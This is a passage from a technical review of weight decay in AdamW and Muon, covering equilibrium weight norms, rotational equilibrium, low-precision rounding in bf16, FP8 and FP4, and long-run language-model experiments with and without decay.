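Alignment also changes how the equilibrium norm depends on the learning rate and the decay coefficient. When a is much smaller than √(2ηλ), which is 0.009 in the example, the norm is proportional to √(η/λ), so quadrupling λ halves it. When a is much larger, the norm approaches a·u/λ, which does not depend on the learning rate, and quadrupling λ divides the norm by four.

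### How long the weights take to settle

Without alignment, the gap between r² and its equilibrium value shrinks by a fraction 2ηλ per step. The relaxation time, after which about 37% of the gap remains, is therefore

1/(2ηλ)

In the example this is about 12,000 steps, a little over 1% of a million-step run. A constant outward alignment of 0.01 lengthens it to roughly 21,000 steps, because the cross term shrinks along with the weights and offsets part of the decay.

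Short runs with weak decay end before the weights reach their equilibrium norm. Kosson and colleagues found this in a small translation model, where the decay was too weak to have much effect before training ended. At the example's learning rate, lowering λ to 0.01 would extend the relaxation time to about 120,000 steps. A falling learning rate lowers the equilibrium norm and also slows the approach to it, so the weights may lag well behind.

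### Momentum and the size of real weights

A realistic value for the alignment has to include the outward push from momentum. With momentum included, each gradient under AdamW adds an RMS of η to the weights, and Kosson and colleagues obtain an equilibrium RMS of

r = √(η/2λ)

or 0.046 in the example. This corresponds to an alignment of about 0.02. For Muon, the alignment of 0.027 that Apte fitted at a similar learning rate would give 0.056. A typical weight in the example would therefore be around 0.05, not 0.009.

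Su (2025), in *Asymptotic Estimation of Weight RMS for AdamW*, derives the same formula differently, by averaging over all past gradients. Su first makes a quick estimate that treats each update as perpendicular to the weights. With β₁ = 0.9, that estimate is too low by a factor of √19 (about 4.4), entirely because it misses the effect of momentum. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) makes the same simplification and leaves out momentum. It finds that the ratio of gradient size to weight size, both measured in Adam's rescaled units, settles at √(2λ/η).

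Su's full formula also covers gradients with a steady component, which the noise-only calculation leaves out. If R is the squared ratio of the steady part to the noise, the weight RMS ends up at

r = √((R + ηλ/2) / (1 + R)) / λ

Even a steady part only 1% as large as the noise (R = 0.0001) would more than double the example's equilibrium RMS, from 0.046 to 0.11. If the steady part dominates completely, r approaches 1/λ, the upper limit for an update with an RMS of one. Su considers this unlikely in ordinary training.

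Ding (2026) measured the terms of the recursion directly in *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics*. Ding trained a 70-million-parameter language model for 20,000 steps, with a peak learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.01, and split each change in the squared norm into alignment, squared update and decay terms. During the first 5,000 steps, alignment made up 88–94% of their combined magnitude in all four random seeds. By the end, alignment accounted for 49.9% and decay for 48.6%, so the two nearly cancelled, and the weight RMS had levelled off at 0.087.

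Momentum would produce almost the same split from pure noise, though Ding attributes the alignment to the learning signal. With β₁ = 0.9, momentum makes the squared norm grow 19 times as fast as the squared updates alone would, so alignment should supply 18/19 of the growth, or about 95%. Ding measured 95–96% up to step 10,000 and 97% at the end. The noise model also closely predicts the size of the weights. Applied to Ding's learning-rate schedule from a starting RMS of 0.02, it predicts 0.083 at step 10,000 and 0.086 at step 20,000; Ding measured 0.084 and 0.087.

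The match is close for a calculation with no fitted constants, but one small model is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger. The run was also too short to reach equilibrium, since the relaxation time at its peak learning rate was 50,000 steps. Growth and decay balanced at the end because the learning rate had fallen to a tenth of its peak, and growth from noise falls with the square of the learning rate while decay falls only in proportion to it.

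### Rotational equilibrium

In a scale-invariant layer, only the direction of the weights affects the output. What matters for learning is therefore the angle by which an update turns them, which is roughly the size of the update divided by the size of the weights. Kosson and colleagues use this angle as their measure of the effective learning rate. At the equilibrium norm, it is

√(2ηλ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁))

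for AdamW. In the example, the weights turn by 0.0021 radians, or 0.12 degrees, per step.

Kosson and colleagues call this state rotational equilibrium. The formula contains neither the size of the gradients nor the initial size of the weights, so layers that differ in both should end up turning at the same rate. If a layer's weights are smaller than their equilibrium size, each update turns them further than it would at equilibrium, but it also lengthens them by more than decay removes, so the turning slows down. If they are larger, decay shrinks them and the turning speeds up until it reaches the equilibrium rate. In the example, weights that start at an RMS of 0.02 initially turn more than twice as fast as they do at equilibrium. Kosson and colleagues suspect that this fast initial turning is one reason training benefits from a warmup, in which the learning rate rises gradually from a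 low value.

Without decay, nothing restores the angle, and it keeps shrinking as the weights grow.

The angle depends on the product ηλ and the norm on the ratio η/λ, so doubling the learning rate and halving the decay coefficient doubles the weights without changing the angle. For a scale-invariant layer, the two settings are nearly equivalent once the weights have settled, but the one with the higher learning rate needs a number format that can represent values twice as large. The higher learning rate also makes biases and normalization factors, which developers usually exempt from decay, move twice as far per step.

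Kosson and colleagues tested the prediction in a ResNet-50 image classifier and in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model that they had modified to make its weights scale-invariant. The measured angle converged to the predicted value in all scale-invariant layers, and it was often close to the prediction in the unmodified GPT-2 model too. The ResNet's output layer turned more slowly than predicted because its updates pointed partly outward, which has an effect similar to lowering the decay coefficient.

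It is less certain whether equal turning matters for the quality of the trained model. When Kosson and colleagues made some neurons turn faster than others, accuracy fell, even after they retuned the settings. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* describes an experiment whose result seems to conflict with this. After every update, the training program rescaled each layer to cancel the growth caused by the perpendicular part of the update. This hardly changed the training of an image transformer on ImageNet over 90 epochs, though it should have if the balance between that growth and decay were important.

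Momentum weakens this objection considerably. With β₁ = 0.9, the perpendicular part of each update accounts for only about one nineteenth of the growth. The rest comes from the outward part, which the experiment left in place. Removing that one nineteenth would lower the equilibrium norm by less than 3%, so the theory of Kosson and colleagues would also predict a nearly unchanged run.

### What decoupling changes in Adam

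All of these results rely on decay being proportional to the weights. An L2 penalty loses this property in Adam, which divides the penalty term by the recent size of the gradient. The weights still settle at a finite size, but that size depends on the gradients. For scale-invariant weights, Kosson and colleagues calculate that the equilibrium norm grows as the cube root of the gradient's size, measured at the same weight norm. If one layer's gradients are eight times as large as another's by this measure, its weights end up twice as large and change direction half as fast.

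Kosson and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with AdamW and with Adam plus an L2 penalty, then compared the best run of each. All layers turned at similar rates under AdamW, but with the L2 penalty the rates differed by a factor of about 30. Producing that difference under AdamW would take a thousandfold difference in learning rate. The L2 run had about 0.5% lower validation accuracy. Forcing all layers to turn at the same rate roughly closed the accuracy gap, which suggests that unequal turning caused most of it, at least in this small image classifier.

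### What decoupling changes in Muon

In Muon, an L2 penalty would add λW to the gradient before the optimizer sets all singular values of the update to one. That step discards the size of its input, including the penalty's. If the loss gradient dominates, λW only slightly changes the update's singular directions. If λW dominates, the update moves every singular value of W towards zero by the same amount.

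In a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix with one singular value of 50 and another of 0.5, decoupled decay at the example's settings removes 0.0021 from the larger and 0.000021 from the smaller in each step. If an L2 penalty made up the entire gradient, it would remove 0.0038 from both in each step under Moonlight's scaling. The smaller would reach zero after about 130 steps and the larger after about 13,000, although the penalty is meant to restrain the largest directions of the matrix.

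Decoupled decay multiplies the whole weight matrix by one number, so the ratios between its singular values do not change. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026), which an AI system wrote almost entirely, makes the same observation in its analysis of how Muon shapes these values.

### Could an L2 penalty limit the weights as well?

An L2 penalty also limits the size of the weights, so decoupled decay is not necessary to stop their growth. As a weight w grows, so does the penalty's contribution λw, and once this outweighs the gradient of the loss, the update points towards zero. In Adam, this happens when the weight's size is roughly the typical gradient divided by λ. In Muon, it happens once λW dominates the momentum buffer. Whether an L2 penalty is enough to keep a language model stable has to be determined by experiment, and researchers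 have tested this on GPT-2.

An L2 penalty's limit on weight size depends on the scale of the gradients, so it can't be calculated from the optimizer's settings alone. Suppose the loss changes from an average over 1,000 tokens to a sum, which makes every gradient 1,000 times larger. AdamW behaves almost exactly as before, because neither its updates nor its decay depends on the scale of the gradients. With an L2 penalty, the same coefficient has a thousandth of its former influence, and the penalty dominates only when weights are 1,000 times larger than before. Gradients also change during training and differ between layers, so a coefficient that restrains one matrix may be far too weak for another.

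### Why small weights do not guarantee small outputs

Numerical problems depend on layer outputs as well as weights, and the theory gives a much weaker bound on outputs. If the input to a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix has an RMS of 1, the hard limit of 90 on the spectral norm allows an output RMS of up to 90.

The guarantee is almost useless for operations that multiply two outputs. Attention normally divides the dot product of a query and a key by the square root of the number of entries in each. Even after this division, if the query and key matrices were both at the hard limit and each vector had 128 entries, the logit could reach about 1.5 million, more than 20 times the largest number fp16 can represent. Limits on the three matrices of a gated feed-forward unit multiply in the same way.

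Using the equilibrium norm instead of the hard limit still leaves a wide range of possible spectral norms and logits. At a weight RMS of 0.024, the spectral norm of a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix can be anywhere between 1.1 and 48. If the query and key matrices have no particular relation to their inputs, the logits typically have a magnitude of about 1. At the same RMS, logits can exceed 400,000 in the extreme case where both matrices concentrate their entire norm on the input direction and in one attention head. Training aligns weights with inputs, but the equilibrium calculation does not determine how much.

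Decay also does not act on the residual stream itself, where many moderate block outputs can add up to a large total. A normalization factor exempt from decay has neither a hard limit nor an equilibrium of this kind. If it grows tenfold, so does the input to its block, even if every weight matrix stays the same size.

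## Numerical analysis: what large values do in low-precision arithmetic

Large values can overflow, or they can stay within range but carry a larger rounding error. bf16, the usual format for work outside the 8-bit and 4-bit matrix multiplications, almost never overflows but rounds coarsely.

### Overflow

fp16 ends at 65,504, and training can easily reach that. Squaring an entry of 256 gives 65,536, so a normalization layer that computed its root mean square in fp16 would overflow on a moderately large input. The result is infinity. If a later step subtracts infinity from infinity, as softmax does when it subtracts the largest logit from all the others, it produces NaN ("not a number"), and any sum that includes a NaN is NaN too. Within one training step the damage can reach every weight. Overflow in fp16 is therefore sudden and easy to notice.

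Overflow in FP8 is harder to notice because no NaN appears. Scaling factors normally prevent it, but if a sudden spike is too large for the current factor, an entry that should be 2,000 after scaling becomes 448, the maximum in E4M3.

The instability that D'Angelo and colleagues found in bf16 training without decay is unlikely to start with overflow. In bf16, a value of 300 would have to double about 120 more times to overflow. In the earlier example without decay, the weight RMS rose from 0.10 to 0.86 between step 100,000 and step 1,000,000, which is about three doublings. Even the output of a gated feed-forward unit, which can grow with the product of three matrices, would double only about nine times. A run that has already diverged can overflow, but then the overflow is a result of the divergence.

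### What a "high-precision range" can mean

Liu and colleagues wrote that the weights and layer outputs in their Muon runs grew until they were "exceeding the high-precision range of bf16". Taken literally, this is puzzling, because bf16 has no such range. Its relative rounding error is as small at 300 as at 1. If every number in a chain of additions and multiplications became four times larger, only the exponents would change, so the rounding errors would grow by the same factor as the results.

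About half of all bf16 values lie between −1 and 1, so absolute precision gets worse as values get larger. This is harmless as long as all the quantities involved grow together. It causes errors when a large number is added to something that has not grown with it, such as an optimizer update of fixed size or the output of the next block, or when it is passed to an exponential function. The term "high-precision range" makes sense only for operations like these.

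### Weight updates that rounding discards

In the earlier example, each step changes a typical weight by 0.000084. Near 0.02, bf16 values are 0.000122 apart, so the update is more than half the spacing and the weight rounds to the next value. Near 0.05, the spacing is 0.000244, so the update is less than half the spacing and the weight rounds back to its old value. With a learning rate this low, a bf16 weight above 0.03125 stops changing unless some updates are larger than typical. Even with decay, the estimated equilibrium size is about 0.05, which is above this threshold.

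An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training*, turn this into a model for a whole matrix. Rounding discards changes below a threshold of 1/510 to 1/256 of the weight, depending on where the weight falls between two powers of two. The model uses the lower figure, τ = 1/510, for all weights, and treats weights and updates as independent, normally distributed random numbers. If ρ is the RMS of the updates divided by the RMS of the weights, then

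share of updates discarded = (2/π) · arctan(τ/ρ)

share of total update size retained = 1/√(1 + (τ/ρ)²)

With the example's update RMS of 0.000084, this gives:

| Weight RMS | Updates discarded | Update size retained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 28% | 91% |
| 0.05 (near equilibrium with decay) | 55% | 65% |
| 0.10 (100,000 steps without decay) | 74% | 39% |
| 0.86 (1,000,000 steps without decay) | 97% | 5% |

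Because τ is at the low end, the true losses would be somewhat higher. The model also leaves surviving updates at their original size, but real rounding changes them. At a weight of 1.5, for example, an update of 0.002 is lost and one of 0.004 becomes 0.0078.

An and colleagues then trained language models with 240 and 600 million parameters, once in float32 and once with weights, gradients and optimizer state in bf16 and no master copy. With Muon, the switch to bf16 raised the final validation loss by 1.15 in the smaller model and 0.94 in the larger one. The smaller model's perplexity rose from 20.6 to 64.8. They also tested MACRO, their variant of Muon, which resets each weight matrix to a fixed norm after every step. With the version that fixes the Frobenius norm, the same switch raised the loss by only 0.017 and 0.024.

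Muon did so badly partly because rounding also discarded the weight decay, as An and colleagues found. The weights grew almost as if there were no decay. After about 2,500 steps, the updates to one of the key matrices were about 0.2% of the size of its weights, close to the point where bf16 rounding discards them.

The model's predictions match the timing of the loss gap in the MACRO runs fairly well. As the learning rate fell in the smaller model, the predicted share of update size retained dropped from 86% at step 6,800 to 35% at step 8,200 and 8% at the end, while the measured loss gap grew from 0.0007 to 0.0073 and 0.0172. But when An and colleagues kept the final learning rate five times higher, which should have raised the retained share at the end to 38%, the gap shrank only to 0.0123, so discarded updates may explain only part of the gap. The comparison used one random seed, and the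 bf16 runs also rounded gradients and optimizer state.

### Earlier experiments and three remedies

The problem was known well before Muon. Zamirai, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting BFloat16 Training*, asked whether processors with only 16-bit arithmetic units could train neural networks, and found that rounding of the weights was the main obstacle. For plain gradient descent on a smooth loss with a model that can fit every training example, they proved that rounding cancels a whole step once

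‖w − w*‖ ≤ ε/(αL + ε) · min|w*ⱼ|

Here w* is the optimum, α the learning rate, L a bound on how quickly the gradient can change, and ε the rounding unit, 1/256 for bf16. Training stops short of the optimum, and it stops farther away when the optimal weights are larger. Lowering the learning rate also increases this distance. The result does not carry over directly to AdamW or Muon, because their steps stay about the same size near an optimum, but the size of the update relative to the weight still determines when training stops.

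Their experiments traced the accuracy loss to storing the weights in bf16. A BERT language model reached 84.3% accuracy on a text-inference task when trained in 32 bits and 77.5% when trained entirely in bf16. Storing only the weights in 32 bits, with all other results rounded to bf16, restored accuracy to 84.3%. The same change closed the gap with 32-bit training in an image classifier and an advertising model. These models were small by today's standards, and the researchers simulated the bf16 arithmetic in software.

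The master-weight method keeps the weights in 32 bits. In float32, adjacent values near 0.05 are less than 0.000000004 apart, so the example's update and its decay step of 0.0000021 both register almost exactly. The bf16 copy that the model computes with still moves in jumps of 0.000244, about once every three updates if they all point the same way. But it is never more than half a jump from the master weight, and the rounding errors do not accumulate.

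Zamirai and colleagues tested two alternatives that need only 16-bit numbers. One is stochastic rounding, which picks one of the two neighbouring values at random, with a higher probability for the closer one. In the example, a weight near 0.05 has a 34% chance of moving by a full spacing of 0.000244, so it moves by 0.000084 on average. Decay also works again, because each decay step has a chance of just under 1% of moving the weight. However, stochastic rounding adds noise with an RMS of 0.00012 per step in this case, which is larger than the update itself. The noise increases with the spacing, so larger weights get noisier updates, although they no longer stop moving.

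The other alternative, Kahan summation, stores what each rounding discards in a second bf16 number for each weight and adds it to the next update. This doubles the memory needed for weights. In the example, the first update leaves the weight unchanged, but at the second, the accumulated 0.000168 exceeds half the spacing and the weight changes. An image classifier trained on ImageNet reached 75.7% accuracy in 32-bit training, 67.1% in plain bf16, 75.5% with stochastic rounding and 75.6% with Kahan summation. Stochastic rounding matched 32-bit training on five of seven tasks, and Kahan summation matched it on all seven.

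Liu and colleagues' distributed version of Muon keeps master weights, so discarded updates probably did not cause the problem in their runs without decay. If precision was the cause, the problem more likely arose in the layer outputs.

### Adding small outputs to a large residual stream

Residual connections in bf16 have the same rounding problem as bf16 weight updates. If one entry of the residual stream is 300 and the next block adds 0.8, the sum rounds back to 300 because the neighbouring bf16 values are 298 and 302, and the block's contribution is lost. If the block adds 1.2, the sum rounds to 302, so the entry increases by 2.

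Losing a single contribution hardly matters, because 0.8 is less than 0.3% of 300. But if 60 blocks each add 0.8, the exact sum is 348 and the bf16 result is still 300. Backpropagation makes this worse because it treats the addition as exact. Each block receives a gradient as if its output had been added to the stream, so training keeps adjusting an output that has no effect.

This affects only entries that are large compared with what the blocks add to them, which are usually activation outliers. If the stream's total and the blocks' contributions both grow tenfold, the relative rounding error does not increase.

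A simple solution is to keep the stream in float32. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this for a model with 501 billion parameters, where the training software converts each block's output to float32 before adding it to the stream. Near 300, float32 values are about 0.00003 apart, so a contribution of 0.8 survives almost unchanged. Reflection AI also normalizes block outputs and scales them by depth to limit the stream's growth. Training software usually still converts each block's input back to bf16 before the matrix multiplications, so a change from 300 to 300.8 may be lost to rounding there, while a change from 300 to 348 is large enough to remain.

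### Large logits in the softmax

Softmax turns an absolute error into a relative one. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits, so an error of 0.25 in one logit changes the ratio by a factor of e^0.25, or about 1.3, whether the logit is 1 or 1,000. In bf16, the possible error grows with the logit:

| Logit near | Largest rounding error | Change in ratio, one logit off | Change in ratio, both off in opposite directions |
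|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 7.4 | 55 |

Logits of 1,000 and 1,001 both round to 1,000, so two tokens whose probabilities should differ by a factor of 2.7 get the same probability. This matters only if the largest logits are close together. If the highest is 1,000 and the next is 950, the top token gets practically all the probability with or without rounding.

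To preserve their precision, logits have to stay in float32 from the matrix multiplication onwards. If the multiplication rounds them to bf16, converting them to float32 afterwards doesn't recover the lost precision. Subtracting the largest logit before taking exponentials, which all standard software does to avoid overflow, doesn't recover it either.

### What attention kernels keep in float32

Current attention kernels (programs that each carry out one operation on the processor) do this. FlashAttention-3, which is widely used, adds up the products of queries and keys in float32 and takes the exponential before rounding, so the errors in the table don't arise there. Some error remains because the queries and keys are in bf16. For a logit of 1,000 made up of 128 equal products, rounding them causes a typical error of about 0.2, a tenth of the largest error in the table.

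The kernel does round several later results to bf16: the attention probabilities before it multiplies them by the values, the attention output it saves for the backward pass, and the gradient with respect to the logits. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) traces a training failure to the multiplication of the probabilities by the values. Rounding errors usually go in both directions and largely cancel. In the failing case, the results were mostly negative, and the roundings away from zero were larger than those towards it. In one example, a result just below −4.703 was rounded to −4.719. Over many additions, such errors build up a bias in the output, which distorts the gradient.

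Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, found a similar failure that developed late and without any overflow or NaN. They trained a 450-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens with FlashAttention-3. Training looked normal for the first half, but then the gradient norm grew a thousandfold, and the final loss was 0.2 higher than in an otherwise identical run with float32 attention. When they froze the model and recomputed only the backward pass of attention in two of its 24 layers in float32, the gradient norm fell by more than a factor of 100. The forward pass was bit-for-bit identical, so almost all of the original gradient was numerical error.

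Part of the error came from the saved output, and the rest came from rounding the logit gradients to bf16. For each query, the gradients with respect to its logits add up to exactly zero before rounding. The kernel computes the query's gradient by multiplying each logit gradient by the corresponding key and adding the products, so anything all the keys have in common should cancel. After rounding, the logit gradients no longer add up to zero, which adds an error term to the query's gradient equal to their small sum times the average key.

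The effect can be large, as in an example with four keys that all have 65,536 as their first coordinate. The logit gradients are 1.0029, −1, −0.0029 and 0, and attention scales the result by 1/8. The first coordinate of the query's gradient should be zero because the logit gradients sum to zero. But bf16 rounds 1.0029 to 1, so the sum becomes −0.0029 and the coordinate becomes −24.

Correcting the saved output stopped the gradient norm from exploding, but the errors in the affected layers' query gradients were still larger than the gradients themselves. Typical attention logits in those layers reached 40,000 to 50,000, compared with less than 10 in a run with accurate gradients. Growth and rounding error evidently reinforce each other, because inaccurate gradients enlarge the logits, and the larger keys that come with them make the gradients less accurate. Chen, Dong and colleagues restored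 the zero sum after rounding, which made each training step 4.7% slower, and the model then reached the same loss as with float32 attention. Others have changed only the forward pass. According to Chen, Dong and colleagues, Kimi K3 keeps the attention output in float32 during training.

These results qualify the conclusion of Zamirai and colleagues that rounding outside the weight update matters little. That held for the small models they tested, but they did not test attention with very large keys. It is unclear how much weight decay would help, because the error relative to the true gradient depends on the ratio of the average key's size to the distances between keys, and shrinking the key matrix uniformly leaves that ratio unchanged. Decay could still help indirectly if it kept keys from becoming long and nearly alike during training.

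### Outliers in FP8 and FP4 blocks

When a group of values shares a scaling factor, one large value can make the small ones lose precision or round to zero, even though the large value itself stays accurate. The larger the group's largest value, the closer to zero the factor scales the others.

FP8 tolerates a large value in a group quite well because each value has its own exponent bits. In E4M3, values keep their usual relative precision until they are about 29,000 times smaller than the largest in the group, and they round to zero only when they are about 460,000 times smaller. In FP4, values round to zero when they are more than 24 times smaller than the largest.

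In block-scaled formats, the ratio between values in a block matters much more than their size. If an NVFP4 block has fifteen values of 1 and one of 3, the scale factor doubles them to 2 and 6, which FP4 represents exactly. If the largest value is 30 instead of 3, the software has to divide by 5, and the other fifteen become 0.2, which rounds to zero. If all sixteen values had grown tenfold together, the scale factor would have absorbed the growth, and the stored values would still be 2 and 6.

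In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) tracked such outliers through the training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model with softmax attention and a 1.3-billion-parameter model with linear attention, which doesn't use softmax. Large values appeared in changing positions early in training and later settled in a few fixed coordinates. More values became zero in layer outputs than in weights, and the last layers had some of the most extreme values. In the softmax model, the largest attention logit rose only from 4 to 10, so harmful outliers can develop while the logits are small enough for bf16 to represent well.

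Because the outliers stay in place, the software can correct their rounding errors at every step while checking their locations only occasionally. Dong and colleagues did this and kept the most sensitive operations in higher precision, which reduced the linear-attention model's loss gap relative to bf16 from 0.94% to 0.58% after 60 billion tokens.

Decay does not directly reduce this kind of error, since it shrinks all the weights in a matrix by the same fraction and leaves their ratios unchanged. It may also contribute to outliers. In a gated feed-forward unit, an output becomes especially large if the corresponding rows of W_gate and W_up point in the same direction, because the same input then makes both factors large and the output grows with the square of the input. Dong and colleagues saw these rows become more aligned throughout training and, citing earlier work, attributed this to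 long training with weight decay. The trend alone is not enough to separate the effect of decay from that of long training.

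## Language models trained with and without decay over long runs

After its first attempts to use Muon on larger models, Moonshot AI suspected that growing weights were a problem, and in February 2025 it published an experiment that tested weight decay as a remedy. Liu and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter language model on 100 billion tokens in three ways: with AdamW, with the original Muon, which has no decay, and with Muon plus decoupled decay. Each run used almost five times the compute-optimal amount of text (the amount that gives the lowest loss for the computation spent), which was about 21 billion tokens for a model of this size in Moonshot's scaling experiments.

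### An early lead that reversed

In a plot by Liu and colleagues, Muon without decay was ahead of Muon with decay at first. At step 24,000, its validation loss, measured on text kept out of training, was 0.023 lower, according to the plot's labels. At step 66,000, near the end, Muon with decay led by 0.017, and it also finished ahead of AdamW.

A loss difference of 0.017 matters because losses improve slowly at this stage. In the scaling law that Moonshot fitted for Muon, loss is proportional to computation to the power of −0.052. At a loss of about 2.3, a lead of 0.017 is equivalent to roughly 15% more computation. This conversion is rough because the law describes models trained for the compute-optimal length.

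Su writes in *Why Did We Choose to Try Muon?* that when the team first used the original version of Muon, the loss fell quickly, but Adam soon caught up, and quantities inside the model showed signs of collapse. The team guessed that the lack of weight decay was the cause and added it. Muon then stayed ahead of AdamW throughout. The order at step 24,000 was Muon without decay, Muon with decay, AdamW.

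Su's explanation, which the team worked out only afterwards, is that decay limits the weights, and therefore also layer outputs and especially attention logits. Su does not mention bf16 in the essay. Liu and colleagues do, but they give no figures for the growth they observed in weights and layer outputs.

The weight sizes they did publish come from short side experiments with decay. After 4 billion tokens, the query matrices had an RMS of 0.035 and the feed-forward matrices 0.049. If the feed-forward RMS had kept growing as the square root of the number of steps, it would have reached about 0.25 after 100 billion tokens. Linear growth would have taken it to about 1.2, but neither size is a problem for bf16.

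### The 16-billion-parameter run

Moonshot then trained Moonlight itself with Muon and λ = 0.1. Moonlight is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only about 3 billion of its 16 billion parameters. Training covered 5.7 trillion tokens, or about 175,000 steps. The learning rate rose to 0.00042, the value in the worked example, and then fell to a tenth of that by 5.2 trillion tokens. In the last stage it rose briefly to 0.0001 before falling to zero. The run was long enough that decay alone would have shrunk the initial weights to about 2% of their original size.

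Liu and colleagues saw no spikes in the loss or the gradient norm. In some layers, the largest attention logit exceeded 100 early in training and later declined. Only about one logit in 10,000 was above 100. They also applied decay to the learned factors in the normalization layers. They call this crucial for stability because it prevented very large layer outputs, but they show no run without it.

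Moonlight had no counterpart trained without decay. Moonlight-A, the version trained with AdamW, used the same settings, including the decay coefficient. The large run therefore shows that Muon with decay can train stably for trillions of tokens, but the evidence that decay improved the loss comes from the 800-million-parameter model.

### Coarse rounding or smaller relative updates

Liu and colleagues were right to write only that the growth "might hurt" performance. To show that bf16 was responsible, they would have had to repeat the run without decay in float32, as D'Angelo and colleagues did with GPT-2, but their paper reports no such run.

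Weight growth would lower the effective learning rate even with exact arithmetic. In the worked example, an update falls from about 0.17% of the size of the weights when their RMS is 0.05 to 0.01% when it is 0.86.

Shrinking relative steps could explain why models trained without weight decay lead early but fall behind later. When steps get smaller, the weights fluctuate less around a good solution and the loss drops quickly. But if steps shrink too soon, the model learns slowly for the rest of the run. Decay keeps the relative steps larger, so the loss is somewhat higher early on but can keep improving later.

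Glentis, Li and Hong (2026), in *MuonGS*, derived a limit on that later progress. They add up the learning rate divided by the weight norm over all steps so far:

C_T = Σ η_t / ‖W_t‖

Between step s and step T, a weight matrix can change by at most √p · (C_T − C_s) relative to the larger of its norms at those two steps, where p is the smaller dimension of the matrix. If the norm grows linearly, C_T grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, so the bound on relative change is no larger for the second half of a million-step run than for steps 50,000 to 100,000. With decay, C_T grows at least in proportion to the number of steps.

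Glentis and colleagues suggest that this explains why Muon progressed slowly in Moonshot's experiment. But linear growth is the worst case, and the difference was smaller in the language models they trained. The bound also covers only how far the weights can move, not whether moving farther would lower the loss.

### Matching the size of the steps

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, separated the size of the weights from the size of the steps. They trained a model using AdamW with λ = 0.1 and recorded its effective learning rate, then trained the same model without decay. The second run's loss curve deviated substantially from the first run's when they kept the original learning rate, but stayed within 0.0048 of it on average when they adjusted the learning rate throughout training to reproduce the recorded effective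 learning rate.

If large weights were harmful in themselves, for example because of rounding, the two curves should have separated. They also matched more closely than chance variation would suggest. In one of their models, with 124 million parameters, changing only the random seed shifted the loss by 0.011 to 0.016 on average. In 26 further comparisons, they set both the learning rate and the weight norm, and the average difference stayed below 0.005 whether they used AdamW, Muon or a third optimizer. When a run with controlled norms starts behind and later overtakes, they call it "delayed acceleration", and they cite Moonshot's experiment as an example.

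Liu, Zheng and colleagues used small models, with at most a billion parameters, and normalized queries and keys, which limits the attention logits. When they removed this normalization, the average difference rose from 0.0023 to 0.0052, and it reached 0.0184 when they also fixed the learned factors in the other normalization layers. Moonshot's 800-million-parameter model followed the Llama architecture, which does not normalize queries and keys. Large logits may therefore have contributed to its higher loss without decay, even if smaller relative steps were the main cause.

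Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence with the Muon optimizer, using a different method, in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*. They trained a 162-million-parameter model for 3,200 steps, once without decay and once with decay during the first 320 steps only. The run with decay ended with a loss 0.017 lower. They measured the relative step sizes in both runs and reproduced each sequence in new runs that held every weight matrix at its initial norm. The final loss was 0.022 to 0.023 lower with the step sizes from the run with decay than with those from the run without it.

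The weights had the same norm in all of these new runs, so rounding errors caused by larger weights cannot explain the difference. Most of the gain came after decay had ended, when the weights were still smaller than in the undecayed run. The results show that smaller relative steps are enough to produce a loss difference about as large as Moonshot's, but other factors may also have contributed, because the method required a modified optimizer and averaged the step sizes over layers.

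### Runs in which decay did not help

Long training without decay does not always cause problems. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested decay in two models with a billion parameters each: an autoregressive model, which predicts the next token, and a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked tokens. On 96 billion tokens, each seen once, neither model benefited from decay, and both converged faster without it, even though their parameter norms grew larger.

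For the autoregressive model, run length does not explain why this result differs from Moonshot's. The model was trained on 96 tokens per parameter, compared with 125 in Moonshot's experiment, and both figures are about five times the compute-optimal amount. Diffusion models need more data. Ni and colleagues estimate that 94 billion tokens is compute-optimal for a diffusion model of this size, so the diffusion run was not long by that standard.

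The learning rate is not a convincing explanation either. Ni and colleagues used 0.0002 for models of this size, compared with 0.00088 in Moonshot's scaling experiments, but their batches were smaller, so their run had about 183,000 steps. The product of learning rate, decay coefficient and number of steps determines how much decay can change the weights. If both teams used λ = 0.1, this product, calculated at the peak learning rate, was 3.7 for Ni and colleagues and 5.8 for Moonshot, which is not a large difference.

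The learning-rate schedule may matter more. *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) compares models trained with weight decay, whose norms still grew, with models whose norms were fixed. The models with growing norms stayed ahead to the end when the learning rate was constant for most of the run, but the fixed-norm models eventually overtook them under a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually from early on. Norm growth gradually reduces the step size, which a cosine schedule already does but a constant learning rate does not. Ni and colleagues used both kinds of schedule. If their decay comparison used a constant learning rate, norm growth may well have helped the undecayed models.

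Their models also normalized queries and keys, which would have helped them avoid Moonshot's problem if large logits were part of it. This explanation is still a guess, because none of these studies measured the benefit of decay with and without the normalization.

### Training on the same text 96 times

In a second pair of experiments, Ni and colleagues trained both kinds of model on only one billion tokens, repeated 96 times. Without decay, the autoregressive model had a much higher validation loss and much worse benchmark results. The diffusion model was largely unaffected, probably because its training masks different tokens on each pass, but it still finished better with decay on every measure.

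The total number of tokens was the same as in the first experiments, and without decay, parameter norms grew in all four cases. Only the autoregressive model trained on repeated text degraded severely. Weight growth alone was therefore not enough to cause the damage, and overfitting is the most likely explanation. Preventing overfitting is the classical use of weight decay, so the claim by D'Angelo and colleagues that decay is "never" useful as a regularizer seems too strong for models that see the same text many times.

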